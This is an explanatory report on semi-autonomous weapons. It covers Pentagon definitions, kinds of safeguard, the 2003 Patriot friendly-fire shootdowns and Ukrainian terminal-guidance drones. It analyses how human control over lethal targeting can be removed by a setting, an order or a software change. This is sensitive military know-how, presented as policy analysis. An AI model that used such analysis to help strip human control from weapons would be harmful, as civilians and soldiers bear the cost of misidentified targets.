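# Can safeguards on semi-autonomous weapons be removed in a crisis? Technical barriers versus procedural and policy controls

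## What a semi-autonomous weapon is, and what counts as a safeguard

A semi-autonomous weapon carries out part of an attack by itself and leaves the choice of target to a person. Many armed drones and guided missiles work this way, as do some air defence systems in some settings. Governments cite this human choice as a reason to trust the weapons. When Bloomberg asked in June 2026 about a revised American doctrine on targeting, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

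How much that assurance is worth depends on what keeps the person involved. The weapon may be unable to find a target without help, or it may be able to but wait for a person because of a setting or a regulation. In peacetime these arrangements look much the same from outside, since in each case a person chooses the target and the weapon attacks it. The difference matters when a government at war wants to remove the person, because it can change a setting or a regulation without having to give the weapon a new ability.

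### One strike, step by step

A drone attack has seven steps: search, detect, identify, select, approve, steer and detonate. People and software can share these steps, as they do with VGI-9, a targeting system widely used on Ukrainian drones. It is fitted to first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots fly by watching video from an onboard camera. Kateryna Bondar traces a strike by a drone with VGI-9 from launch to impact in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from July 2026, Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a typical strike by one FPV drone, including an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

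| Step | What a person does | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The pilot flies to the area and scans it on the video feed | Shows how badly jamming affects the radio link |
| Detect | The pilot notices an object | Nothing |
| Identify | The pilot judges what the object is | Enlarges part of the picture |
| Select | The pilot locks the system on to the object | Holds the lock |
| Approve | The commander decides whether to attack | Nothing |
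| Steer | The pilot can make small corrections while the link lasts | Flies the final descent |
| Detonate | Usually nothing | Usually nothing beyond bringing the drone to the target, where the charge goes off on impact |

The commander's approval counts only if it comes before the pilot switches on the lock, because the drone then attacks without further human input. Software flies roughly the last 100 to 1,000 metres, a phase known as terminal guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which cites Bondar's research. Detonation needs no separate order either. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens and the drones detonated automatically on impact, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

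This division of labour is one of several. In early 2025, pilots still steered the vast majority of Ukrainian drones by hand all the way to impact. Other equipment automates more of the pilot's work. CSIS describes a Ukrainian module called ZIR that spots objects by itself and locks on to them from a kilometre away. It can recognise infantry, civilian cars, artillery and tanks, among other things. With ZIR, the software detects and identifies the target, and a person who approves the attack is judging the software's suggestion.

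### The Pentagon's definitions

Much of the debate takes its terms from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". To select a target is to decide which individual object or specific group to attack, and to engage it is to carry out the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

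The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must choose what it attacks. Software may handle nearly everything else without changing the weapon's classification. It may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target.

People outside the Pentagon more often classify weapons by the human's place in a loop. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon needs neither approval nor supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with those that have a human in the loop. The Pentagon calls a weapon with a human on the loop "operator-supervised" and counts it as autonomous, because the supervisor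 can stop an attack but does not choose the target.

"Semi-autonomous" only loosely matches "in the loop", because an operator may select a group of targets. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation that reconnaissance had found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The operator selected the formation, but nobody has looked at the individual vehicles the drones would now pick out, and the definition does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one.

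A bigger difficulty is that the two definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* choose its own targets, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has chosen. Taken literally, both definitions cover a drone that can choose targets but has orders to wait. The Pentagon's approval rules resolve the overlap by intent, so a weapon is exempt from the extra review for autonomous systems if none of its modes is intended for autonomous use. Two identical drones can therefore belong to different classes if their users plan to use them differently.

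The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, is close to a real example. It can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator *on* the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator *in* the loop. Just Security attributes this restraint to "system design and standard operating procedure". It would help to know how much each contributes, because changing the design may require the manufacturer, while changing the procedure requires only an order.

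How a weapon is used in the field can also make it unclear whether it is semi-autonomous. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, states that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report on the drone's possible autonomous use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, some analysts called it fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

Some ordinary missiles are classified as semi-autonomous because of how their crews use them. A "fire and forget" missile needs no guidance from its crew after launch, and some types pick up the target with their own seeker only once in flight. The Department of Defense still treats these missiles as semi-autonomous because they "rely on TTPs [tactics, techniques and procedures] to maximize the probability" that only selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The safety of an unselected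 vehicle therefore depends largely on how carefully the crew launches the missile.

Some critics think these definitions focus on the wrong part of the system. Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's 2026 paper that people still picture the weapon as the thing that flies, while software upstream of it combines sensor feeds and proposes or assigns targets. They would count that software as a weapon system once it can select and engage targets without an operator. This matters for safeguards because an operator who merely passes on a program's choice may have decided very little, even if the drone follows every command.

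Vitaliy Goncharuk, who has a commercial interest because he runs a company that develops autonomous systems, defines autonomy more narrowly than the Pentagon does. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (2025), he calls a system truly autonomous only if it can carry out a whole mission without human instructions or outside data. Under the Pentagon's much broader definition, the Israeli Harpy, which could detect and attack radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous already. Such differences in definition probably explain why Bondar and Mande can write both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. The rest of this report uses the Pentagon's definitions.

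### Five kinds of safeguard

Some weapons leave target selection to a person because they do it poorly. They have a *capability gap*, meaning a function that the weapon lacks or performs poorly. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that automatic target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Eight years later, Bondar reported similar trouble in Ukraine with decoys, fog and dense towns, though the usual range of recognition in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. No one has to enforce a capability gap, but it does not physically stop anyone from using the weapon. A drone that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can still attack either, so the gap restrains only a commander who minds the mistakes or the wasted drones.

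An *engineered lock* is a feature designed to stop the weapon acting without authorisation, even when its user wants it to. VGI-9 has a modest one, a PIN that someone must enter before the mission to turn on the targeting function. An enemy who captures the drone without the PIN cannot use that function. The PIN does little against the drone's own side, because the crew has it. Whether a lock could bind the owner is a harder problem, but some commentators want one that does. The headline of *Trump's AI mandate*, a September 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, calls for "hardcoding human control".

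An *operating mode* is a safeguard on a weapon that is already able to act without an operator. It is a setting that determines which steps the weapon takes itself and which wait for an operator. Most of the weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen found able to acquire and attack targets alone were defensive systems under human supervision, meant to fire by themselves only when people would have too little time to respond. The designers of such a system expect someone to change the setting and build in a way to do it. The Pentagon requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off.

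A *procedural control* is a rule about how people use the weapon, such as a rule of engagement or a requirement that a certain officer approve. The commander's decision in the Ukrainian strike is an example. Bondar writes that the pilot activates the lock-on, but describes no mechanism that checks whether the commander has agreed, so the control depends on discipline and training.

*Policy controls* govern which weapons an armed force may build, field or use. They include directives, contracts, statutes and treaties, and some are much more binding than others. A 2021 Pentagon memo that set out six tenets for responsible AI is among the weaker ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten military AI projects about the memo, including some projects for identifying targets. Officials on four projects said their requirements did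 not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The finding is slightly weaker because some of the projects were at an early stage.

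One weapon usually has several of these at once. A drone might recognise vehicles well and people badly, wait for approval because of a setting, and belong to a unit whose orders forbid changing that setting. If the order were withdrawn, the setting would remain, but someone might then change it immediately.

### Four questions, and four kinds of crisis

Safeguards as different as a PIN code and a treaty can be compared by asking who can remove them, how long removal takes, what equipment or skill it requires, and who would notice.

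Safeguards that are equally easy to lift may differ in whether lifting them leaves a trace. A commander can drop the rule that every strike needs approval with a spoken order and no equipment, and possibly nobody outside the unit would learn of it. A Pentagon waiver, which lets an autonomous weapon skip the extra review in cases of urgent military need, takes a decision by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and no technical skill, but the law now requires notice to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. Closing a capability gap takes engineers. Even fitting the ready-made ZIR module to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month, according to CSIS, and the manufacturer is likely to know.

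"Crisis" here covers four situations, and a country may face more than one at once. In a sudden attack, time is short. Missiles may arrive faster than a crew can judge them, or in numbers too large for it to approve each shot. The pressure is then to change the weapon's operating mode, and only a change that takes seconds helps.

Jammed communications create a different problem, because they can cut the weapon off from an operator who may be willing and alert. Most remotely operated weapons depend on a continuous link, and without it many crash or drift off course. Terminal guidance helps if the pilot chose a target before the signal failed. If the jamming comes earlier, the armed force can accept the loss of the drone or let software choose the target. Goncharuk considers the second the only real option where links and satellite navigation are unreliable. That conclusion holds only if the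 mission must go ahead, and a commander may doubt that it must.

A long war that is going badly puts pressure on safeguards more slowly. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Goncharuk cites a member of a Ukrainian drone unit who said that training a new pilot to a basic level takes at least three months. Bondar found that learning to use a drone with autonomous features takes between half an hour and a day. Such shortages give an army a reason to automate one step after another, and a war of several years gives its engineers time to overcome technical barriers that would have lasted through a week of fighting.

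The fourth situation is a declared legal emergency, in which a government acquires powers to suspend ordinary rules or to compel companies and officials to cooperate. The declaration leaves the weapon itself unchanged, but it may affect whether a statute still applies, whether a supplier can refuse a request, and whether anyone who notices the removal of a safeguard has the standing to object.

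## Patriot and other air defences: full autonomy as an operating mode

The pressure to change a weapon's operating mode is greatest during a sudden attack, and air defence crews have worked under that pressure for decades. Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. Three American systems are among the best documented: Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects a ship at close range; Patriot, a land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles; and Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and weapons. Each can already pick a target and fire without anyone's approval. This requires no new part or program, so only orders, training and the crew's judgement limit the use of this ability.

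### From radar contact to launch

All three start with radar, which detects an object by its reflection and measures its path and speed. Classification can then be quite crude. The Phalanx computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its present path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. An object that meets these criteria qualifies as a target, even if it is not a missile.

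Patriot and Aegis cover much more sky, so they also have to distinguish enemy aircraft from friendly ones. They use an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A correct answer identifies a friend, but a missing answer is weak evidence of an enemy because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Operators can also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark where it is safe to fire. If several threats arrive together, the software ranks them.

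Up to this point the operating mode makes little difference. John Hawley, a psychologist working with the US Army, had studied Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that from then on, semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop, while automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, still able to abort a missile in flight. A confused or distracted operator who does nothing therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode and permits one in automatic mode. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode has few points at which the crew can influence an engagement short of halting it.

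The main argument for such a mode is the shortage of time. Britain's Rapier system takes six seconds to detect a target and launch a missile. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step, and he makes a similar argument about saturation attacks, in which many missiles arrive at once. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, are the extreme case because they must react before a human could approve the shot. One that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired from at least 400 metres away.

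Armed forces use the automatic setting more freely on some systems than on others. Lacking public detail, Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that guns like Phalanx normally run in the mode where they fire unless stopped, because they are a ship's last defence. Aegis crews reserve full automatic operation for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War. The engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot mattered less than a missed warhead. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, and Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" for that setting, meaning that it coped badly with ambiguous cases. Crews had good reason to use the automatic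 mode against Iraqi Scuds, since the semi-automatic mode could not keep up with ballistic missiles. The Army then came to rely on the automatic mode, and Hawley's warnings in 1992 had no effect.

### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. The descending Tornado had met the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft did not answer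 the IFF query, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit.

The battery could have caught the error in other ways. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

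Two days later, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody died. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot.

This last incident happened because of the way commanders had tried to prevent another one. After the loss of the Tornado, they wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens. Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". To prepare for a possible engagement, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." With the software in automatic mode, that amounted to an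 order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker to search for a missile and found the Navy jet instead.

Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under stress. Either way, the standby rule was a procedural control, and the officer unintentionally removed it within seconds by speaking one sentence. An Army board later reconstructed the sequence because a pilot had died. If the ghost track had vanished in time, there might have been little reason to investigate.

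Semi-automatic mode might well have saved the Navy pilot, since nobody had decided to fire. The Ministry of Defence describes the launch against the Tornado as the Patriot crew's own decision, and a crew that had accepted the computer's classification would probably have approved the shot in either mode.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, blamed weak data exchange between air defence units and the IFF system, which was already known to perform poorly in exercises. It also criticised Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol and the Army's training, which taught operators to trust the software. The panel thought this approach suited heavy missile attacks but not Iraq, where in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

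Those numbers make false alarms a serious problem even for good software. If, for illustration, Patriot had mistaken one sortie in every thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real ones, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five. The actual record was far better. Patriot crews fired at two friendly aircraft, and the panel judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It called the missile defence a substantial success overall, which is partly why nobody proposed abandoning automation.

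The British inquiry also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley, who led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the incidents, attributes much of this to complacency after 1991. The Army had cut training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews, and its training rewarded rote drills. The job made matters worse, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. An Army general described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that officials often treated the requirement for human control as met if "a warm body" was at the console. He concludes that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one in practice.

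Ding traces the problem to an earlier stage. He says the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, left feedback from operators until the design was almost finished, when it was too late to change much. He doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, because they would still have had little time or information for overruling the computer. The two explanations are compatible, but better training makes supervision a stronger safeguard only if the display gives operators some independent reason to disagree with the computer.

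### What changed afterwards

The quickest remedy was an order from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units. After the second shootdown, it forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request authorisation, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

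Both procedures and software later changed. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch and began using cases like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the system's classifications, though it did not make the training much longer. Ding also reports software upgrades and changes to the operators' displays. But when the Army tested later upgrades, operators still made similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

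In 2017 Hawley wrote that Patriot still had its automatic mode and that the Air Force still held the authority to fire. That arrangement is a stronger safeguard than a battery's own standby rule, because removing it takes a decision by a higher command. But removing it may not take longer. The Air Force imposed the restriction by order during a war, and a commander who expected a saturation attack could presumably relax it the same way.

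Keeping a person in charge of each launch has not prevented disasters either. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending to attack. Ding notes that the display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads.

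In a more recent case, both equipment and judgement were at fault. In the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, the captain of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, decided to fire on an American F/A-18 that his ship had misidentified as a cruise missile launched by Yemen's Houthi rebels. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived, and a second missile narrowly missed another jet. The sailors on watch did not know that their IFF was failing, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. After the first reports of a mistake, the strike group's watch officer took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

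The value of human approval depends largely on how much time and information the person has. This weakens the case against automatic modes in air defence, where operators have little of either. It also makes human approval a less reassuring safeguard for any other weapon.

### Does the precedent extend to drones that hunt people?

Governments have accepted automatic air defences for decades, and Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised ones from its extra review. Advocates of drones that choose their own targets can cite this precedent. Supporters of the older air defences usually argue that these systems attack objects rather than people, close to what they protect, while a crew watches. This is a good argument for Phalanx, because few harmless objects match the speed and direction of a missile closing on a warship, and failing to fire may mean losing the ship and everyone on it. The argument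 is weaker for Patriot, which shot down two crewed aircraft in 2003 after classifying them as missiles.

Armed sentry guns also operate in a bounded area, but they target people. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified three models in 2017, all from South Korea or Israel. One of them, the South Korean Super aEgis II, can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step of an attack by itself, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes. In one, an operator must enter a password and fire manually; in another, the gun acts under supervision; and in the third, nobody supervises it in real time. As of 2017, DODAAM said all its customers had chosen the manual mode. The unsupervised mode was still part of the product, so the restraint depended on how each customer configured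 the gun.

These guns detect people mainly by heat and movement, which do not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Some lawyers therefore consider the unsupervised mode unlawful everywhere. Others would allow it where no civilians could reasonably be present, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The second view seems the best argument for letting drones hunt people too, because parts of a front line may be just as empty of civilians. Even there, a drone would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The retired SGR-A1, another of the three guns, could reportedly recognise raised arms, the easiest of these cases.

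Outside such places, the comparison with air defence is much weaker. An operator can draw a boundary for a drone, as crews already do for Britain's Brimstone missile, which can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects cars and buses. But the boundary protects civilians only if the operator knows who is inside it. In a town, civilians may outnumber soldiers as heavily as friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles over Iraq, so even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. The attacker also usually has more than a few seconds to respond to a soldier on foot, and if the drone loses him while waiting for approval, the result is normally just a missed target.

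Supervision is the hardest part of Patriot's autonomous mode to carry over to drones. A Patriot crew can abort a launch because it is still in contact with its weapons, but jamming may cut a drone off from the only person able to stop it. The developers of Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, faced a similar problem when fitting it to unmanned vehicles. According to published details, Trophy shuts down on these vehicles if it loses contact with the remote operator. A drone designed the same way would stop attacking under heavy jamming, when an army would most want it to continue alone.

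## Terminal-guidance drones in Ukraine: what keeps them semi-autonomous

Unlike Trophy's developers, Ukrainian drone makers let a drone carry on and attack if it loses contact after its pilot has marked a target. Terminal guidance makes this possible, but the pilot still chooses the target, so these drones count as semi-autonomous. Some of their makers are also working on drones that find targets without a pilot.

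### When the link fails

Jamming floods a radio frequency with noise until the pilot's signals no longer get through. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres, and larger transmitters cover whole areas, according to CSIS. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones as well. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal, and the link can lag by two or three seconds, long enough for a moving lorry to change position.

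An ordinary FPV drone is therefore likely to lose its pilot close to the target, when steering matters most. Terminal guidance avoids this by taking over before the link is lost. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration near Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a company whose drones dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. In the version CSIS saw, one algorithm follows the marked object through the video and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the object's outline. All this runs on board, so jamming the link no longer stops the drone as long as the target stays in the camera's view.

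A tracker can follow a tank, a school bus or a haystack without identifying it, so the pilot has to judge what to target. A drone that finds targets by itself also has to recognise what is in front of it.

A drone may also lose its link before the pilot has marked a target, and what it does next is called its lost-link behaviour. Many drones crash. The VGI-9 system has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming and the pilot can take over again. A developer quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can either return home or fly on until it regains satellite navigation. None of these behaviours involves choosing a target. But if the jamming extends all the way to the target, flying on or returning home only saves the drone, and the attack fails unless software chooses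 the target. American policy used to prohibit semi-autonomous weapons from choosing targets themselves after losing their link.

Jamming thus gives an army a reason to move the last human decision earlier in the flight. A pilot who marks a vehicle from 500 metres can beat a portable jammer. To beat a stronger one, the pilot must mark the vehicle from further away, where it looks smaller and is harder to identify. Beyond some distance, the pilot cannot make out a vehicle to mark and can only choose an area. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, but cables have drawbacks, so the incentive to decide earlier remains.

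### Prices, numbers and hit rates

Terminal guidance costs little. CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100 in early 2025. The company's own drone, the Lupynis-10, sells for 20,500 hryvnias, or about $480, which Ukraine's Arms Monitor says is comparable to the price of most similar drones without autonomy. Another manufacturer, Vyriy, charges 18,500 hryvnias for a drone with the same module, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*.

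The number of these drones has grown quickly from a small base. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, 10,000 had AI features. In July 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes, Skyfall and Auterion began delivering a single order of 50,000 drones with terminal guidance, which Germany is paying for. But McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms* that, although there are no reliable totals, reports suggest such drones are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

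CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Bondar's research drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and the figures rest on those accounts rather than on a test. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, but some of them had equipment to sell. Success is also defined fairly loosely, because operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

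The size of the improvement depends on the skill of the pilots used for comparison. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions by small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the highly skilled pilots. The Fourth Law claims two to four times as many hits for about 10 per cent more money. Defence Matters reported that claim and noted that nobody had published independent test data.

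A front-line unit that tested the company's module hit the target with all of its first ten launches, according to a Le Monde report summarised by RBC-Ukraine. That would be almost impossible for a drone with a true hit rate of 20 per cent. A drone with a true rate of 80 per cent would manage it in about one in nine such trials, so the result is consistent with the claims but doesn't establish the exact rate. The improvement is probably real and large, but the hit rate measures how often a drone reaches the target its pilot marked, not whether software would mark the right target.

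Two drones from the American company Perennial Autonomy, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, do more than track targets. One is the Bumblebee, a small quadcopter. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces have received tens of thousands of them, according to Rozouvan's *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*. The drone's software identifies possible targets and the operator chooses among them. A source close to the company told Rozouvan that the Bumblebee is "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous". There is no reliable public figure for its hit rate. An American officer assessing the second version declined to give a price because negotiations were continuing.

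The other is the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone for targets well behind the front. It costs about $6,000 and carries 4.5 kilograms, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, a defence source confirmed to Rozouvan that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in the three months to early September 2026. The source said that the drone has a range of more than 200 kilometres and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but gave no hit rate.

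"Targeting" could mean anything from drawing a box around a lorry to deciding which lorry to attack. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's general description of how its mid-range strike drones work. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map. Onboard software then takes over, looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a target it classifies as valid, and steers the drone into a dive.

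If no person confirms the marker, the operator has chosen an area and the software has chosen the vehicle. The Pentagon would call that an autonomous weapon, unless the operator had already selected the particular vehicle or convoy. The ministry's account does not settle this or say which models work this way. The source close to Perennial Autonomy also told Rozouvan that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection, which makes it less likely that the Hornet works this way. Still, by mid-2026 the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons seems to have blurred in ordinary Ukrainian operations, without any announcement that a safeguard was gone.

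### What a drone would need to choose for itself

A drone with terminal guidance already has a camera, a computer, a tracker and controls that can fly it into an object. To choose its own target, it must also search for objects, recognise them and decide which to attack. What prevents this is partly a lack of capability and partly a decision that its maker or user could reverse.

Sensors are a partial barrier to full autonomy. The camera that tracks a tank by day can also search for one, but only at close range. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says that detection becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels, and that good thermal cameras are expensive. According to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, a night version of the Lupynis-10 with thermal imaging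 costs 48,000 hryvnias, more than twice as much as the standard drone, whereas autonomous guidance adds only about a tenth to the price. An army with enough money can largely overcome this barrier, and human pilots also struggle with a poor picture.

Limited computing power is hardly what keeps these drones semi-autonomous any more, although a more powerful computer adds weight and drains the battery. The Bumblebee's second version has about as much processing power as a small mobile phone. Russian drones that reportedly choose their own targets carry a consumer-grade Nvidia computer, versions of which start at $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. American export controls cover data-centre chips but not this class of computer. Nvidia says it does not sell these computers in Russia and cannot track them once sold.

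The largest real gap is in target recognition. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in the spring of 2026 that, in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, including Russian tanks in open fields. A model trained on images of bare ground can fail to recognise targets in snow. After Operation Spiderweb, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them so they would no longer match stored images, and Russian crews have since painted zebra stripes on their vehicles. Developers can retrain the software on new footage, but Russia can then change the paint again.

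American tests show similar limits. When soldiers tested the second version of the Bumblebee against other drones in July 2026, a Janes reporter watched it lock on to a target and then lose it (*Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts*, 2026). An operator said the software has more trouble picking out a drone against trees than against blue sky. A small drone in flight is a harder target than a parked tank, so these tests probably make recognition look worse than it is against vehicles. Developers' own figures can make it look better than it is. The founder of the German company Lancelot Systems says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty, but that figure measures the model's confidence in its answers rather than how often they are right.

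Combining the parts of a self-directing drone is a separate engineering problem. The drone has to process video, track its current and past positions, and turn all this into flight commands. An AI instructor who builds drones for the National Guard expects combining these functions to be harder than any single one. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes navigation systems for Ukrainian drones, said its image-matching software is one piece alongside 35 others that have to work.

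The remaining safeguard is the rule that a person marks the target, and its effect depends on the drone. If the drone has only a tracker, the rule adds no restriction, because the tracker cannot follow a target until someone marks it. If the drone also recognises objects, its software already produces a list of candidate targets, and waiting for a human to choose one is a setting or a design decision. In the Bumblebee, the clearest example, removing the human choice would not require a better camera or computer, but somebody would have to change the software and accept its mistakes. Perennial Autonomy reportedly does not support fully autonomous targeting. Whether a customer could make the change without the company matters more for a wartime safeguard, but this is not publicly known.

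Another maker, The Fourth Law, intends to go further. It gave CSIS a five-stage plan that begins with terminal guidance and includes automatic targeting, which it was already testing in early 2025. It hopes that pilots will eventually only have to launch the drone and give it a point on the map. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that on a new drone with the company's module, a human still finds the target and commits to the strike. The head of the company's test team described this human choice to NPR as a safeguard. The founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that drones might make their own decisions on targets "some years in the future", and argued that Ukraine would lose if it refused to let AI make decisions in defence while Russia used AI to attack. The company's product is semi-autonomous today because that stage of the plan came first.

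### Is the last step only software?

A demonstration in Sweden supports the view that little more than software keeps these drones semi-autonomous. In January 2026, a small drone found several objects on a snow-covered test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link and did not intervene. The drone did not need exotic hardware, but a test range has few decoys, no jamming and nobody trying to hide.

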